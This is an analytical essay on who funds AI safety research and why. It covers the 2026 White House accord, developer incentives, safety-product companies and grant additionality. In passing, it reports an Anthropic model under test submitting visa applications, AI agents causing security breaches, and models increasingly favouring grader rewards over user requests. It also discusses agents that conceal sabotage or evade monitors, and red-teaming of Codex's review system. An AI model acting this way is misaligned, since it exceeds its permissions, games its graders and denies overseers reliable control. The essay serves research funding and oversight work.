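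Employees' bargaining power may not last either. Coxon told the council that at the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to "automate" himself. A developer whose models do most of its research has less need to attract people, so it would have less reason to spend money on impressing them just as its systems became more capable. Even well-informed staff can enforce only what they can observe, and Kokotajlo testified that developers are already poor at noticing misalignment. He said the industry could think it had solved the problem after applying "duct tape that will fall off later".

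### What developers promised the White House

Officials can offer companies things that researchers can't, such as contracts, permission to operate and freedom from stricter laws. When Nvidia and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned." The other signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI.

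*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out what the signatories agreed to. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team, and then an independent auditor or evaluator, should check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

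The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
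| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of independent board members to review compliance (an aim only) |

An outsider can easily tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor had enough access, asked difficult questions or found anything. Stan points out that the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, so a company that wants an easy review has a reason to look for a lenient firm. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board.

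A company that misses these deadlines faces no stated penalty, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law.

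Other laws might catch a company that lied about its compliance. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against businesses that deceive consumers, helps lead the task force. Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements. But because these laws deal with false claims, a company that honestly described a minimal safety programme would face little risk from them.

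The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that one of its purposes was to prevent "overregulation", so developers can't be sure whether officials would punish neglect or excuse it.

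In Spence's terms, the accord does little to separate careful developers from careless ones, because all six were able to sign it. Draft state and federal rules already included outside audits and controls against hacking, so the companies might soon have had to do some of what they promised anyway. The accord could still improve safety by raising the lowest standard among the six. Unlike education in Spence's example, a monitoring team can be useful even when every company has one.

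The money will probably go to a narrow range of work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems. The December commitments give particular attention to preventing this, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This gives companies a reason to buy monitoring for today's agents, but a researcher trying to work out how to control a system that doesn't yet exist has nothing to offer them by 31 January.

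### When caution costs government favour

Governments don't always reward caution. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The military had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk".

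Nolan reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

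Anthropic's direct loss was small, because the Pentagon contract it had won in 2025 was worth up to $200 million, just over 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Losing customers that work with the military could cost it far more, but its revenue was still growing fast.

Anthropic's refusal concerned what people might do with AI, so the government did not punish it for studying loss of control. The case still weakens the idea that officials' trust is a dependable source of money for safety work. Anthropic lost favour by restricting its models, seven months before it signed an accord that asks for careful oversight. A developer could reasonably conclude that disagreeing with officials is more dangerous than neglecting a risk they can't see.

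Recruits and officials may also want opposite things, in which case a developer has to choose which group to build a reputation with. Google accepted a Pentagon contract, and Turner left. Anthropic refused the military's terms and lost the government's business, but it may have become more attractive to people like him.

Officials also find it hard to reward warnings correctly, because even a sincere warning may help the company that gives it, as Karpf suspected of Amodei's call for a slowdown. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American developers.

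### Useful work or appearances

There is a good case that companies fund valuable research because they want to impress people. Safety researchers are experts, so an employer can't easily attract them with work they consider worthless, and once hired, they influence what the company studies. A developer that wants credit for its research also has to publish it, which helps rivals that the developer would otherwise have no reason to help. Reputation may therefore solve part of the public-good problem that financial incentives alone do not.

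The opposing argument is that a developer only needs to satisfy its audience. It can announce a team and then give it little computing power, publish the studies that make it look good, or hire an auditor and allow it little access. The history of OpenAI's 2023 promise fits this argument better, although the team's published work shows that even a broken promise can produce some research.

Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu also notes reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A company that can raise that much privately loses little by waiting, so people who judge a company's caution by what it gives up can learn little from the delay.

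Records of computing use would be more informative. If an auditor had reported every few months how much of OpenAI's computing the superalignment team received, outsiders would have known that OpenAI was breaking its promise before the team's leaders resigned. Surprise tests could similarly show how well a developer's monitoring works. Two developers might each catch 95% of planted sabotage in a test they have prepared for. If an auditor then planted a kind they hadn't seen, and one caught 90% while the other caught 40%, the second had probably designed its monitoring to score well on the first test.

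Developers' motives for funding safety work may become clearer when the reputational reward changes. A developer that funds it to please officials will probably cut back when officials lose interest or turn hostile. Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work in November, nine months after the federal ban, so it was probably not acting only to win this government's approval. It may still have wanted to impress recruits, customers or new shareholders. If AI takes over much of the research and developers stop competing for staff, safety budgets that served to attract recruits should shrink.

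The accord will offer a further test if, once the auditors start work, one of them finds a serious fault in a profitable model. Delaying the model to fix the fault would show that the audit had changed an important decision, while replacing the auditor and releasing the model on time would show that the company was paying for the appearance of an audit.

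## Judging particular lines of research

A developer that funds safety research to improve its products or reputation will probably favour work it can soon use or publicise. Its publications give a rough idea of whether it does.

### What developers have published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% concerned better ways of training models on human feedback and 24% concerned interpretability. Another 13% dealt with robustness, meaning acceptable behaviour on unusual inputs, and 11% with safety tests. One paper studied models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. None was mainly about dangers from AI systems interacting with each other, or about controlling a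 model that might be misaligned.

Delaney and colleagues explained this pattern by three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback serves all three because it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Few customers notice interpretability research, but it impresses the technical staff whom developers want to hire. Developers have little incentive to build deliberately misaligned test models, which don't improve the product and may alarm the public or encourage regulation. A company that has documented a danger is also easier to sue for negligence if the danger materialises.

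The categories are broad. Human feedback includes both methods already in commercial use and "debate", in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Debate is meant for supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were ready to use. The 39% is therefore a poor measure of how much work went into restraining systems more capable than their supervisors.

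A count of papers is also a poor measure of spending, because a month's work by one person counts as much as a two-year project with thousands of chips. Companies may keep research on robustness secret because publishing it would help attackers. The count of zero papers on interacting systems was partly a result of the search method, which relied on words in titles and the first author's employer and so missed Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind for cooperation between AI agents.

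The map is now mainly of historical interest, but a funder can check its forecasts. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control research if outsiders showed it was promising. By September 2026, Apollo Research had run pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the OpenAI pilot, it attacked the automatic review system for Codex, the company's coding agent, to find weaknesses. The forecast for deliberately misaligned models was more pessimistic and has proved less accurate, since Anthropic now uses experiments with flawed training as evidence in its risk assessments.

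*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities in a larger count that runs to March 2025. It classed 383 of the companies' 2,157 papers on generative AI (about 18%) as safety or reliability research, compared with 13% for the universities. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and fabricated answers.

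This result is surprising if companies publish what their customers want, because customers want fewer fabricated answers. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies keep more of their findings to themselves and have reasons to play down faults in products they sell. If so, published papers leave out much of the safety work with the clearest commercial value.

Later surveys cover more of the field in less depth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links, but its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations and full-time staff, which comes closer to measuring budgets, although one reader thought it had missed dozens of organisations. A funder can use these lists to find people to ask, but a gap in them doesn't prove that nobody is doing the work.

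### The case for safety products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that some research on the most serious dangers can pay for itself. He looks for profitable products where improvements made for customers should also improve the safety of much more capable systems. He thinks this is possible for testing tools, interpretability, computer security and automated red-teaming, in which software searches for ways to make a model fail. He considers monitoring AI agents the most obvious case, because nearly every business that uses agents will want to know what they are doing.

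Hobbhahn compares this market with computer security, which he puts at 5–10% of the size of the information technology market. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if their customers spent another 5–10% on keeping AI systems safe, the market would be worth $5–11 billion a year. That could support many research teams, though most of the money would go on running and selling the products.

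Hobbhahn also expects automated safety work to become expensive. Software that invents tests, runs them and learns from the results can use almost any amount of computing power, and he thought it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on this in 2026 or 2027. A company with customers and investors can raise this money more easily than a small charity.

Apollo's history supports part of his case. It began with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the field's richest potential customers, but it still needed donations. It was looking for donors who would commit millions of dollars a year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

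Thirteen months later, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and tests, and said investors had offered more money than it wanted to raise. The new company bought the charity's intellectual property at a price based on an outside valuation. So donors had paid for the early work, before Apollo had a product that investors would back, and they still support its governance work and some of its research.

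Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has attracted far more money. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic as an investor. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and listed Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biological research organisation, as partners. OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches.

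OpenAI's talks to buy Goodfire for $5 billion are the best evidence that a developer might pay a great deal for a tool that explains misbehaviour. But the money would also have bought a team of scarce specialists and a business with other uses, and might have kept both from a rival that already owned shares in Goodfire. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

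Neither company's announcement gives its revenue, and raising money shows only that investors expect the companies to find customers. Some investors may also accept a lower return for the sake of safety, and Apollo says it works with investors who support its mission.

A change of legal form is even weaker evidence of a paying market, because researchers may form a company to get funding before they have sold anything. Luthien, a smaller organisation, also decided to become a public benefit corporation. It said that grants moved too slowly for the market it hoped to influence, but also that its start-up programme accepted only for-profit companies.

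### Whether today's lessons carry over

The case for safety products depends on what Hobbhahn calls transfer. Today's work has to remain useful as AI systems become more capable, and work on common faults has to help with rare and dangerous ones.

Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate AI research to be a scaled-up version of current systems, with better memory and longer training on difficult tasks, so tools for running tests should need only modest changes. Even if people can no longer read a model's reasoning, he expects them to be able to read its code and its exchanges with other software for longer. It is plausible that the tools will carry over to new models, but less plausible that they will work as well. A monitor built for today's agents could be installed on next year's in an afternoon and catch far less of their misbehavior. The UK AI Security Institute has already found that models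 are becoming harder to monitor.

The second kind of transfer is strongest where one defence covers both dangers. A company that limits which files each employee can open also limits what a misaligned agent can reach with that employee's account. A better interpretability method could help explain both a wrong refund and a hidden aim. The transfer is weaker where the dangerous system is trying to avoid detection. An agent that leaks a password by accident doesn't try to hide the leak, so a defence that catches it may miss an agent that does.

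Hobbhahn warns that companies can be "pulled sideways" from the central problem towards short-term profit. For example, a customer's agents might make 10,000 careless errors a year, which cost it $1,000 each, and attempt one act of concealed sabotage, which would cost the customer $1 million and other people $1 billion. A monitor that catches one percentage point more of the careless errors would save the customer $100,000 a year. One that catches one percentage point more of the sabotage would save the customer $10,000 a year on average, and other people $10 million. The customer would therefore pay ten times as much for the first improvement, even though the second is worth about 100 times as much to everyone combined.

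The monitoring company can avoid choosing between careless errors and concealed sabotage only when the same improvement catches more of both. This happens most easily early on, when the basic system is poor and almost any improvement helps. Once the product is good at catching careless errors, further progress on concealed sabotage is more likely to need separate work, which the customer has little reason to pay for.

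There is some evidence of commercial pull and some of resistance to it. Goodfire's best-known results are a method that halved a model's fabricated answers and a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Both are valuable, but neither shows that its tools can find a concealed aim. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes monitors for immediate faults, such as leaked secrets, as well as for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers. Since then Apollo has shifted from attacking developers' monitors towards evaluations inside the developers, which are closer to its original concern. Its board will eventually reserve two seats for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. But Apollo became a company less than a year ago, and the pull will be stronger if a large customer asks for something else.

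### Five lines of work compared

The table applies the six questions from the start to five lines of research. Its answers describe late 2026 and could change quickly.

| Question | Monitoring deployed agents | Interpretability | Test models of misalignment | Mathematical theory of agents | Verifying international agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which part would sell for its product benefit? | Catching leaks, errors and overreach | Finding faults in models; scientific discovery | Material for testing other products | None yet | Some computer security |
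| 2. Would customers see a failure and switch? | Usually, unless the agent conceals it | For ordinary faults | Rarely | No | No |
| 3. Could a buyer check the work first? | Yes, on today's agents | Partly | The experiment, but not its relevance to later systems | The proofs, but not their relevance | Largely, by trying to cheat |
| 4. How much of the loss falls on the payer? | Most of an ordinary loss, little of a catastrophe | The same | Very little | Very little | More for a large country than for any company |
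| 5. Who else has a reason to pay? | Insurers and officials | Developers seeking recruits | Developers that must defend a safety case | Almost nobody | Governments |
| 6. Would the money be enough? | For today's agents | For the saleable part | No | No | Only if governments want an agreement |

Monitoring has the best prospects of the five. A business can try the product on its own agents and cancel if it catches too little. Apollo sells its monitor, Watcher, partly on this basis. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* presents it as a tool for security problems as well as for present and future misalignment, including agents that deceive their users or exceed their instructions. A funder should expect companies to pay for most monitoring of present-day agents, but probably not for research into agents that know about the monitor and are patient enough to wait, or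 for a public comparison of how well competing monitors catch such agents. No supplier wants to finance that comparison either, because its own product might do badly.

Interpretability is harder to classify, because researchers often don't know in advance how a discovery will be used. Developers, investors and scientific institutes already pay for it, so a funder of general tools would be one of many. Checking whether a tool can be trusted when it finds nothing is more neglected. A method that finds half of the causes of fabricated answers is worth buying for a customer who wants fewer of them, but someone deciding whether a model has a hidden aim needs to know what the method could have missed. This checking is slow, produces many negative results and may embarrass the company selling the tool, so it suits academics and independent institutes.

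Since 2024, developers have gained some reason to pay for test models of misalignment, because a safety case needs evidence that their methods would catch a misaligned model. Monitoring companies also need planted faults to test their products. Developers have also become more willing to take part in research with awkward results. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo and OpenAI jointly found that, as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what their graders reward over what users ask for.

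Legal risk still limits this demand. If a $2 million study had a 5% chance of producing evidence that later added $100 million to a damages award, the expected legal cost would be $5 million, more than the cost of the study. A developer in that position would prefer to test for faults it already knows how to fix. Donors and governments therefore have good reason to pay for test models of faults with no known fix, and for sharing those models with researchers outside the companies.

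The mathematical theory of agents, often called agent foundations, has no visible buyer. Researchers in this field try to define ideas such as agency and optimisation exactly. They hope people could then design systems that they have good reason to trust, even in situations where there might be no chance to recover from a first mistake. A company can't use such a theory until it applies to the systems the company builds, and competitors could use a published theorem as easily as the company that paid for it.

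The lack of a buyer doesn't make the field a good use of charitable money. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the field's main supporters, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time. AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems, which makes the proofs easier to produce, but somebody still has to do the harder work of deciding which definitions are worth proving anything about. A funder who supports this work is relying on particular people's judgement, and should probably make several small grants.

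Verification research would help countries check that others are keeping an agreement, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Delaney and colleagues left verification tools out of their map, so its figures don't show how neglected these tools are. Cloud companies already sell some of the technology, such as hardware that can prove which software a computer is running, because customers want to protect confidential data. But no customer needs to know whether a data centre in another country is training a forbidden model.

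Governments have more reason than any company to pay for methods of finding hidden training runs. In the spending model, the harm to the United States was 3,400 times the value of the developer. A government can also test these methods better than it can test most loss-of-control research, by asking one team to hide a training run and another to find it. The United States has paid early for detection research before. In 1959, it began funding research on how to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, 15 years before it signed a treaty limiting the size of those tests.

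### Who pays for what finds no buyer

Developers probably provide the most money, but the amounts are hard to establish. Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work in November, which would come to about $200 million a year at the $2 million per researcher assumed earlier. Some of those people may work on misuse or ordinary product safety, and the company can move them back.

Government programmes are easier to see. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect this kind of long-term project. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with £15 million.

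Open Philanthropy, a donor since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025. Together with the two British programmes, that comes to roughly $135 million from three of the better-known sources of money for work without a product to sell. Goodfire, which has a product, raised $200 million in the two rounds described above, more than all three combined. The comparison is imperfect because the public and charitable sums cover different periods and leave out many other grants.

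Some projects combine several kinds of funding. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would study its models and safeguards from within the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest recent training run of one kind. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work.

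The fourth organisation, Transluce, is a nonprofit laboratory. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will take no payment for the six-week project, although OpenAI will pay for the computing and provide devices and workspace. Transluce therefore has to fund its staff from other sources. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce will report publicly on what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

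OpenAI could easily afford to pay Transluce, but an assessor paid by donors has less reason to be lenient. Delaney and colleagues similarly argued that governments and philanthropists should support safety tests in general, whatever companies spend, because companies benefit from tests that are easy to pass. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such assessments may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or developers ignore their findings.

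### Whether a grant adds anything

A grant may pay for work that a developer would have funded anyway, as in the earlier example of monitoring research. Such a grant can still be worthwhile if it gets the work done sooner or makes the results available to everyone.

Consider a monitoring method that would be useful for the next five years. Without a grant, there is an 80% chance that a developer would produce it a year later, and a 20% chance that nobody would. The grant therefore adds

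0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 years of use

if the method works. With a 90% chance of success, the expected gain is about 1.6 years. A theoretical project of the same cost might have no other possible funder, so that the grant adds all five years, but only a 10% chance of success. Its expected gain is half a year. The theory is the better grant only if a year of using it would be worth more than about three times a year of using the monitor. That may well be true of a theory that made powerful systems trustworthy, but the funder has to argue for it. Showing that nobody else would pay is not enough.

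It also matters what a developer does with the money it saves. If a $10 million grant leads a developer to cut $8 million of similar work and spend the money on training larger models, the grant adds $2 million of safety research. If the safety team keeps its budget and puts half of the $8 million into other safety projects, the grant adds $6 million. So a funder should ask both whether the developer had planned the project and who controls the budget.

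Asking the developer whether it would have paid for the research is useful but not sufficient, because a company that wants free research has a reason to say no. A funder can get better evidence by checking what became of the monitoring proposals it rejected two years ago. If six out of ten found a customer or an investor within a year, a new grant of that kind has perhaps a 60% chance of replacing commercial money. The figure is probably higher for the best applicants, since the rejected proposals were presumably weaker. Older cases may also understate current demand for monitoring, because the July break-in at Hugging Face changed what companies will pay for.

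Applicants can supply evidence too. A start-up that asks for a grant should be able to show which customers it approached and why they declined. If customers said they would pay for the work without the public report, that is a very good reason to fund the public report. If they said they don't have the problem, it may lie in the future, or it may not be real. If the start-up hasn't asked any customers, the funder can delay the grant until it does.

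Donors often do best to pay for only part of a project. Customers might finance a monitoring product, for example, while a donor pays only for publishing its failures, testing it on concealed sabotage, or giving it free to academics. Matching arrangements need more care, because a developer that promises to match donations dollar for dollar adds nothing if it would have spent its share anyway.

Funders may mistakenly treat a broad field as entirely commercial or entirely neglected, when a single laboratory can do both kinds of work. They may take a large investment as proof that the research no longer needs donors, although Apollo kept accepting philanthropic money after it had more investors than it needed. They may also credit their grants with the whole output of a project, even if a company paid for most of it and would have paid for the rest.

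A grant can also help create company demand for research, rather than only replacing company money. When Delaney and colleagues counted no company papers on control, the one paper they knew of under that name was led by researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI were inviting outsiders to attack their monitors. Other causes contributed, including more capable agents and a series of incidents, but early research without a buyer probably helped to show developers what they might want. A funder who had rejected that research because no company was interested would have misread the evidence. Paying for the same work today, however, may replace money that developers are now ready to spend.
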